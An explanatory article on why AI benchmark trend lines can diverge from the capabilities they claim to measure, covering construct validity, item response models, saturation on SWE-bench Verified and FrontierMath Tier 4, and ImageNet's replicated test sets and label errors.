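# When a benchmark trend stops tracking the capability it was built to measure

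## What a capability trend line claims to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. If they keep the same benchmark for years, they can plot the scores of successive systems over time as a trend line. Most readers take a rising line to mean that an ability, such as reading, recognising objects or programming, is improving. Forecasters extend these lines, and AI companies consult them when judging how risky a new model might be. However, scores can rise without any improvement in the ability, or level off while it is still improving.

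SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming, has such a line. Each of its 500 items (an item is one question or task in a test) is based on a problem that users of one of 12 open-source Python projects reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AI system receives the written report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. An item counts as solved if the changed code passes hidden unit tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. These include tests that failed before the original human fix and tests that already passed. The score is the percentage of items solved.

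OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. The best systems therefore went from solving a third of the items to solving nearly all of them in 22 months. Yet OpenAI, which had released the test, had stopped publishing its own scores in February 2026 because it had concluded that gains no longer reflected real improvement in software development.

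Whether the rise means better programming depends on three separate claims. First, the test must measure the same construct (the ability it is meant to measure, as distinct from the score) at every date. Second, a given score or gain on the test's scale must mean the same thing in 2026 as in 2024. Third, testing conditions (the prompt, tools, number of attempts and computing power) must stay comparable from one point on the line to the next.

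### The same construct at every date

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the link between a score and its construct into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For SWE-bench Verified, the phenomenon is skill at real software work, the task is to resolve its 500 issue reports, and the metric is the share of code changes that pass the hidden tests. The claim is usually some version of "AI has become better at programming". Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same score can be good evidence for "fixes small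 faults in Python libraries" and poor evidence for "does the job of a software engineer".

In a 1989 handbook chapter on validity, the psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to this kind of reading: construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something else affects the score. SWE-bench Verified is open to both. The programmers who screened it for OpenAI estimated that 196 of its 500 items would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour, so it barely covers long projects. A model may also have memorized published fixes during training, which would raise its score without any gain in skill.

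Both threats can begin to distort a trend line partway through. Leaving large projects out of a test may do little harm while skill at small repairs and skill at large projects grow together. Once developers improve one skill faster than the other, the same omission makes the trend misleading.

A benchmark's label, such as "reasoning", may also not name a distinct ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They used a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Among capability tests, the rankings often agreed about as well across labels as within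 them. When the researchers predicted the similarity of two benchmarks from shared concept and shared scoring format together, format carried about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). On BBQ, a test of social bias, accuracy scores ranked models more the way reasoning tests do than the way other bias tests do.

Desai and colleagues point out that a single general ability may be lifting all the capability scores, and that they did not remove its influence. This limits what their result can support. A rising "reasoning" line may well reflect real growth, but in an ability broader than reasoning.

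### A scale that keeps its meaning

An item response model is a formula giving the chance of passing an item from the system's ability and the item's difficulty. A common version is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that the system passes the item, and exp is the exponential function. The system's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, b, are on the same scale, so that the system passes half the time when the two are equal. The item's discrimination is a, and a larger a means that the probability of passing rises more steeply as ability goes past the difficulty.

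For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 2, and a system with ability 1, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, p = 1/(1 + 4.48), so the system passes this item about 18% of the time. If ability then grows one unit at a time, the chance of passing rises to 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. These equal steps in ability produce gains of about 32, 32, 13 and 4 percentage points.

A benchmark score averages many such curves, so the bends in its trend line depend on how hard the items are. The six points between 74.9% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified may not represent the same growth in capability as six points gained in 2024, and the slower climb during that half-year doesn't prove that progress slowed.

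The formula also makes the claim about the scale precise, since it requires each item's a and b to be the same for every system at every date. A model that has been exposed to the fix is more likely to solve the item than an equally able model that has not, which amounts to a lower b for that model. If a hidden test rejects correct solutions, p stays low however large θ becomes, and the formula no longer describes the item. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ability has no natural zero. Estimates from two different tests can therefore be put on one scale only if the tests share some items or some test-takers.

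The model simplifies by assuming that each benchmark measures a single ability. Desai and colleagues, who used a version with the same discrimination for all items, warn that this assumption probably does not hold for all the tests they studied.

### Comparable testing conditions

To edit a code repository, a language model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, passes it the results and decides when it must stop. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Because the model was the same, the difference of more than 25 points came from the scaffold.

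The two ends of the SWE-bench Verified line differ in this way. GPT-4o's 33.2% came from a single run on the best of several open-source scaffolds, while Mythos 5's 95.5% is an average over five trials at the model's maximum reasoning effort. Developers also haven't always used the same set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later Claude models on all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 and expects leaving out the other 16 to have a negligible effect.

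Better scaffolds are part of the progress if a trend line is meant to show what the best available systems can do with the best available tools, but they are a confounder if it is meant to show how models have improved. To measure model improvement, the maintainers of SWE-bench run a separate "bash-only" leaderboard and avoid tuning its set-up to raise scores.

### How often benchmark makers check

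Bean and colleagues carried out the broadest review of how benchmark papers handle validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2018 or 2020 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers coded each article on the phenomenon it aimed to measure, its task, its metric and its claims.

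Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. When a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, the questions contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

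The review ends in eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose items that represent the task
- admit the limits of reused data
- prepare for leaked answers
- use statistics
- analyse errors
- argue openly for validity

"Measure only the phenomenon" and "choose representative items" correspond closely to Messick's two threats.

These percentages describe what authors wrote down, so a benchmark without a validity argument may still be a good one. Agreement between reviewers was moderate (a mean of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement, over 46 papers coded by two people). The restriction to conference papers also leaves out tests that companies release on their own, such as SWE-bench Verified. The more serious gap for trend lines is that a paper argues for validity once, at publication, while users keep plotting scores for years afterwards. Bean and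 colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but think leaked items probably helped raise its scores over time.

### Which part breaks

Many writers explain such decay with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Campbell observed in the same decade that the more weight officials place on a number in social policy, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is supposed to monitor.

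Both men predict that pressure will spoil a measure, and developers do press hard on popular benchmarks, but neither observation identifies which part of the chain has failed. A suspiciously fast rise might come from training on the test items, from scaffolds fitted to the test or from a grader that accepts incomplete work, and each needs a different fix. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant offer a finer classification that splits Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that a symptom alone does not reveal which of the four is at work. Some failures also need no pressure at all, such as an answer key that was already wrong when the benchmark was released.

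The main mechanisms are these.

- **Saturation** is the state in which a test can no longer reliably tell the best systems apart, often because it has run out of hard items.
- **Faulty labels and graders** mark right answers wrong or wrong answers right.
- **Shortcuts** are patterns in the test data that yield right answers without the intended ability.
- **Contamination** is exposure of a model, before or during the test, to the test's items or answers.
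- **Task-distribution drift** is a change over time in the mix of tasks in the test, or in the real tasks it is meant to represent.
- **Construct change** is a change in what a score reflects, or in what people take it to show, while its name stays the same.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate less than two years after release.

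### Errors of level and errors of slope

Any of these mechanisms can make a trend line wrong in two ways. The reported score at time t is S(t) = T(t) + e(t), where T is the score a perfect measure would give and e is the error. If e is constant, the line has a level error, meaning it sits too high or too low but rises at the right rate. If e changes over time, the line has a slope error, meaning it rises too fast or too slowly.

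For SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a machine had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that baseline. After this adjustment, the automated grader scored the models 24.2 points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on their ability. Still, a naive reading of the benchmark score overstates the models' level of performance by a large and well-established margin.

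The evidence on slope is much weaker. The grader's line rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' line, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects, scikit-learn, it changed sign. METR calls the result weak evidence.

Even a firm result would need careful interpretation, because whether the gap looks like a slope error depends on the scale. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. If the benchmark score rises from 40% to 80%, the acceptable share rises from 20% to 40%. The gap between them doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, which looks like a slope error. But the ratio between them is unchanged, so by that measure the grader is exactly as lenient as before.

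Which errors matter depends on the question. If a trend line rises 30 points a year, a constant error of 24 points shifts the estimated date for crossing any threshold by almost ten months. The same error doesn't affect an estimate of whether progress is speeding up, as long as it really is constant.

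## How saturation hides further progress

A trend line can flatten while ability keeps growing at the same rate, even if every answer key is right and testing conditions never change. Suppose a test's items are all equally difficult, their discrimination a is 1, and the best system's ability starts one unit below the items' difficulty and rises by one unit a year. The item response formula then gives these scores.

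| Year | Expected score | Gain over the previous year | Information per item, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | – | 79% |
| 2 | 50% | 23 points | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 23 points | 79% |
| 4 | 88% | 15 points | 42% |
| 5 | 95% | 7 points | 18% |
| 6 | 98% | 3 points | 7% |

The first three scores rise by 23 points a year, so a forecaster who had only those might expect about 96% in the fourth year. The actual score is 88%, and by the sixth year the annual gain has fallen to 3 points. The curve looks like a rapid advance followed by a stall. Most real tests mix easy and hard items, which makes the steep middle of the curve longer and gentler, but the curve still flattens once the hardest items are easy for the best systems.

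Solving the formula for ability gives

θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p))/a

where ln is the natural logarithm. In principle this turns 88%, 95% and 98% back into equal steps. Near the top, however, the result depends on a handful of items. On a 500-item test, going from 250 right answers to 255 raises the estimate of ability by 0.04 units. Going from 490 to 495 raises it by 0.7 units, most of a year's growth in this example. A perfect score gives an infinite estimate, so it sets a lower limit on ability and no upper one.

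### Which items carry the information

An item is most informative about a system when the system's chance of passing, p, is near one half. If that chance is 98%, we learn little from a pass, because a far stronger system would have passed too. An item that is far too hard is equally uninformative, because weak and strong systems both fail it. The slope of the item's curve, a·p(1 − p), is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability, and it is largest at p = 0.5.

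Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown value. For one item it is a²p(1 − p), and the information from separate items adds up. The last column of the table shows its decline. By year six, 500 items measure the system's ability about as precisely as 35 items of the right difficulty would.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model on the same idea, in which an item best distinguishes between systems when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading ones, and loses value when developers are exposed to it. As systems improve, the hardest items therefore become the most useful. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing such items rises ever more steeply, because few experts can write them. If that is right, benchmark developers will find each saturated test harder to replace than the one before.

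### How far apart two scores must be

A benchmark score is an estimate, because its items are a sample of the many that its makers could have written. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about one percentage point for a score of 95% on 500 items. The standard error of the difference between two independently tested models near that score is √2 times as large, or about 1.4 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, their scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 2.7 points, to be distinguishable, and a model at 95% can improve by only five points.

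Testing two models on the same items can sharpen the comparison, because only the items on which their results differ count. Suppose model A fails 25 of 500 items and model B fails 15. If A also fails all 15 that B fails, their results differ on ten items, and B passes all ten. Two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided about one time in 500. If A and B share only five failures, B passes 20 items that A fails, and A passes 10 that B fails. Equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in ten. The scores are 95% and 97% in both cases, so a leaderboard that lists only totals doesn't show how strong the evidence is that B is better.

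### How common saturation is

The most systematic study of the problem is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They credit a 2022 survey by Ott and colleagues with describing patterns of saturation, but note that it gave no numerical criterion. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and it may start to separate models again after a technical advance.

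Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

- n_eff = √n
- SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff)
- R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first- and fifth-place scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the five scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

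Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root in the first line to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, since sizes range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. It makes a 500-item test count as if it had only 22 items. If the test's best model scores 95% and its fifth best 93%, the index is 0.92, which is very high saturation. With all 500 items in the formula, it would be 0.17, which is low. When the researchers used full item counts for all their benchmarks, the rank order changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

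The formula also omits the second half of the definition. It measures how tightly the top scores cluster and treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 40% can produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to separate in practice.

The study's candidate benchmarks came from widely cited benchmark papers and from 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Those reports used 190 benchmarks in all. Tests were kept if they were text-only and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and enough recent scores. Tests from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them. Some additions, such as multilingual tests, filled gaps and brought the total to 60. Of these, 29 showed high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category.

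Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that went with saturation:

- **Age.** The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. This difference is not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties together.
- **Test size.** Larger tests were less saturated. This was the other consistent predictor, but part of the effect follows from the index itself, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same spread of scores.
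- **Private test sets.** Keeping the items secret made no detectable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so the study could have missed anything but a large benefit.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the experts.

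The researchers think that years of repeated optimization against a fixed target bring the top scores closer together. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The same pattern would appear under a simpler explanation, that models have had more time to improve since the older tests came out.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems for Epoch AI. Each writer typically spent several weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website suggested that AI might not solve some problems for decades.

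Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

These figures come from more than one version of the test. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the limit. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also lists repairs in January 2026 to one problem's grader and another's wording. The largest change came in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Faults like these can cause right answers to be marked wrong, which puts a false ceiling on scores. The jump from 38% to 83% spans the June revision, so some of it may come from the repairs.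 Measuring how much would require scoring the same models on both versions.

The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 right answers out of 41. With so few problems, two independently tested models that score around 90% must differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable, but a model at 90% can gain at most 10. Tier 4 therefore stops being able to rank the best models well before any of them reaches 100%.

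When Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, it used the word in another sense. Sina explains that at least one model had by then solved each problem in at least one attempt, with Astra solving the last unsolved problem. This shows that no Tier 4 problem is beyond current AI, but it doesn't show how reliably any one model solves them or whether two models differ.

A plateau can also appear long before a test runs out of hard items. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that 32 runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. It concluded that repeated attempts would not take the models of the time much further. That was a limit of those models, and within a year Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier.

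Other plateaus come from the test's conditions. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and measures how efficiently it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning across requests. Whether the benchmark is saturated therefore depends on which scaffold counts.

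### Saturation as mastery

A flat trend is accurate if the best systems solve nearly every item because they have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that this happens, and regard saturation as harmless when a valid test shows real mastery. A high score shows mastery only if the systems solved the items by methods that would also work on new ones and if the test covers the whole ability in question.

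On the first point, the evidence from Tier 4 has improved. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit without a full argument. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several of the problems, found that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved two of them correctly, but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. When Astra solved the last unsolved problem, Pantone said its approach was close to his own.

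Coverage is the weaker point, because mathematical research also involves writing proofs that others can follow and crediting earlier work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems in October. The best system, which ran Astra inside a more elaborate scaffold, solved nine. Astra alone solved seven, and a system built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, solved none. Ten problems are too few to say confidently that the best system is better than Astra alone, but both clearly did better than the open-weight system. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Astra has mastered the kind of question in Tier 4, but not everything people might mean by "research mathematics".

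Tier 4 scores have almost no room left to rise, but scores on harder problems can still improve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to write proofs that the proof-checking program Lean would accept, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none. Because human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, the low score isn't evidence against mastery of ordinary research. For now, the test is too hard to rank the four systems that scored zero.

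No model can beat Astra by more than one problem on Tier 4, but progress above that ceiling soon became visible elsewhere. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI released in October 2026 on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, though no one had yet confirmed that the Lean versions of the problems matched the originals. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

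Small gains near the ceiling can matter in practice. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and steps fail independently, a system that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish the job 67% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% will finish it 82% of the time. A single 500-item test cannot reliably detect the difference between 98% and 99%.

### Claims that survive saturation

A saturated test still sets a lower limit on what the best systems can do. If its items and grading are sound, it also shows when systems reached a milestone, such as solving nearly all of the Tier 4 problems by September 2026. It remains useful for smaller, cheaper or older systems that score in the middle of the range, and a new model's sudden drop to 80% can reveal a serious fault. Researchers can also track the price of reaching a fixed score. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tracked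 fixed levels of performance in this way and found that the cost of a given level had fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years.

Once a benchmark is saturated, rankings of the leading systems and forecasts that extend the trend line are no longer reliable. A near-perfect score also doesn't rule out weaknesses that the test didn't cover. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

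Scores that level off near a benchmark's maximum are also not evidence that progress has slowed. In October 2026, a month after Tier 4 saturated, Stewart reported that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, was still rising as fast as before.

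## What new test sets and new labels showed about ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for a decade rising accuracy on it was the best-known evidence that computer vision was improving. Its makers took category names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and searched Flickr and other websites for pictures of each. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to review the candidates for one category at a time and select the pictures that showed it. A picture entered the dataset if a clear majority of the workers who saw it selected it.

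The version of ImageNet that became a benchmark has 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Researchers train a model on about 1.3 million labelled pictures and test it on 50,000 others. These 50,000 are called the "validation set", but they serve as the test because the organisers never published the labels of the real test set. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's best guess matches the picture's single label. Top-5 accuracy also counts a picture as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses.

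AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has a top-1 accuracy of about 56%. The best models reached 83% by 2018 and 91% by 2022. Researchers have tested three conclusions that readers could draw from this trend: that newer models recognise objects better in new photographs of the same kind, that each gain in score reflects an equal gain in accuracy, and that the improvement carries over to other kinds of picture.

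### A second test set

By 2018, research teams had been comparing models on the same 50,000 pictures for years. A team that tries many designs and publishes the one with the best score may be overfitting by selecting for quirks of those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set from scratch in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to find out how much of the upward trend in scores came from this overfitting.

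The researchers searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidates for one category, with instructions modelled on the original ones. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate their selection frequencies too. For each category they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals', and they removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

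Most models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test set. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the best model on the old test, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. In top-5 accuracy, the best model's drop equaled about five years of progress. These drops are too large to be chance, since with 10,000 pictures the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way.

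The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet came third on the new test, and AlexNet was 64th on both. A straight line fits the scores closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old test was associated with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one.

This is the opposite of what heavy overfitting would produce. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so a larger share of their score should fail to carry over to new ones. If half of the 26-point gain from AlexNet to PNASNet had come from quirks of the old pictures, the gain on the new test would have been about 13 points, but it was 28. Recht and colleagues suggest that neural networks trained in similar ways may be too alike for choosing among them to cause much overfitting. They also point out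 that their test would miss overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, which would be an error of level.

The slope above one is weaker evidence for another of their conclusions, that better models are also more robust. Points are easier to gain near the middle of the range, and the new scores are closer to it, so comparing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from the item response formula is safer. On that scale, PNASNet leads AlexNet by 1.32 on the old test and 1.20 on the new one. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore carried over, whereas heavy overfitting would have made scores on the new test stall.

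The large drop depended on how the researchers chose pictures. When they took the ten pictures with the highest selection frequency in each category, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points compared with the old test. When they took any pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, it fell by 3.2 points. All three new sets had correct labels and came from the same Flickr candidates, yet accuracy varied by about 14 points across them, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks since AlexNet.

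### How noisy votes made the new test harder

If selection frequency matters this much, an error in matching it could explain the drop. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. These estimates are right on average, but matching on them introduces a bias.

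They explain it with two piles of coins, one two-headed and one fair. If we flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time. Its record matches that of a two-headed coin, but it will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips. Flickr candidates are like the fair coins because most are worse examples of their category than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a selection. A Flickr picture that seven out of ten workers select is therefore more likely to owe its count to luck than an ImageNet picture with the same count. Matching the counts produces a new test set whose pictures are actually harder to recognise than ImageNet's.

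A simplified model shows how the bias depends on the number of workers, n. Engstrom and colleagues let the true selection frequencies of Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and those of ImageNet pictures follow Beta(α + 1, β), which sits slightly higher. The matched set is then a mixture of the two, in which

share that follows the ImageNet distribution = n/(n + α + β)

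With α = β = 2 and ten workers, this share is 71%, and the other 29% of the set is no better than unfiltered Flickr pictures. The share rises to 91% with 40 workers and would reach 100% only with infinitely many.

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture from both test sets to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old pictures and 73% for the new ones, which made the new pictures look slightly easier. With the fresh votes, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, which made the new pictures look clearly harder. After reweighting the new pictures to match the old ones and correcting for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues put the accuracy gap at 3.6 points (± 1.5), down from 11.7 (± 1.0). They also found signs of the bias in the original votes, where using five workers per picture instead of ten widened the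 gap from 12 points to 14, as expected from this bias.

The correction also changed the slope for the models tested, from 1.13 (± 0.05) to 1.01 (± 0.09). This removes the evidence that later models had become more robust, but the case against overfitting remains largely unchanged, since gains on the old pictures still carried over almost one for one to the new ones. The correction relies on a statistical model of the votes, and the remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, differences between workers, or a shift over the years in what workers counted as a good example. Anyone who rebuilds a test can guard against the main problem by selecting items with one group of raters and checking the match with another.

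### Wrong labels and missing labels

A rebuilt test set can reveal overfitting to the original pictures, but not a fault that both versions share. Both ImageNet test sets accept only one label per picture, and those labels came from asking workers about one category at a time. A worker who is shown a feather boa and asked whether it is a "quill" may well say yes, but would have chosen "feather boa" if both names had been on the screen. Many pictures also show objects from several categories, and some categories, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", are practically the same.

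Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model's predictions to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 test labels as suspicious and asked five workers about each. The workers rejected 2,916 labels, or 6% of the whole set. Experts then examined a sample that included unflagged pictures and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones. In more than half of those cases, the label left out a second object. The expert review raised the estimated share of problem labels in the full set to nearly 20%. The estimate is about 9% if we count only labels the experts judged wrong.

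*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete count. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 pictures, drew a box around each object they noticed and recorded every category that applied. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% on pictures that showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category.

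Earlier relabelling projects had estimated that between 11% and 22% of the pictures fit several categories. Some covered only part of the test set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists one that relabelled 40% of the pictures and another that relabelled 20%. Volkov and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they first told annotators to label every visible object, however small. Their labels are not final either, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and could see models' suggestions while they worked.

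Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect system can get. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a system that recognises every object correctly can't score above 88%, and a system can score higher only by repeating some of the errors. Missing labels lower the limit further. In Volkov and colleagues' labels, 57% of the pictures have exactly one right category, which matches the old label, and another 31% have several right categories, including the old label. A perfect system that picked among the right categories at random would agree with the old labels on at most 73% of the pictures. In practice it would do better by naming the most prominent object, but the old label often came from the search term used to find the picture, which may not describe the most prominent object.

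Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models and found that correcting the labels left their overall ranking largely unchanged. On the wrongly labelled pictures alone, however, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet fell from first to 29th after correction, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The corrections for these pictures came from the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, which somewhat exaggerates the reversal. Still, the result raised the possibility that strong models were learning to predict labelling errors.

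### Gains that followed the annotators' habits

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested whether this had affected the trend line. They used 19 models to generate candidate labels for the old pictures, then chose the six models whose candidates best covered the right answers. If every model's output matched the original label, they kept that label. For the other 24,889 pictures, they showed five workers up to eight candidate labels at once and asked whether each object was present. They called the new labels ReaL. A model's answer counts as right if it matches any of the labels kept for that picture.

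Recht and colleagues labelled new pictures the old way, and the other study relabelled the old pictures, so together they separate two possible problems with the benchmark trend, one in the pictures and one in the labels. Four models show the pattern.

| Model | Original test | Rebuilt test set | Old pictures, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 44.0% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 67.0% | 84.8% |
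| NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 72.2% | 87.6% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | – | 90.6% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 22 points on both the original and the new labels. From NASNet to Noisy Student, it rose by almost 6 points on the original labels but only 3 on the new ones. Across all their models, Beyer and colleagues found that each additional point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half of the models and 0.51 in the stronger half. They split the models in the middle, at an original accuracy of about 77%, so that figure does not estimate where the slope changed.

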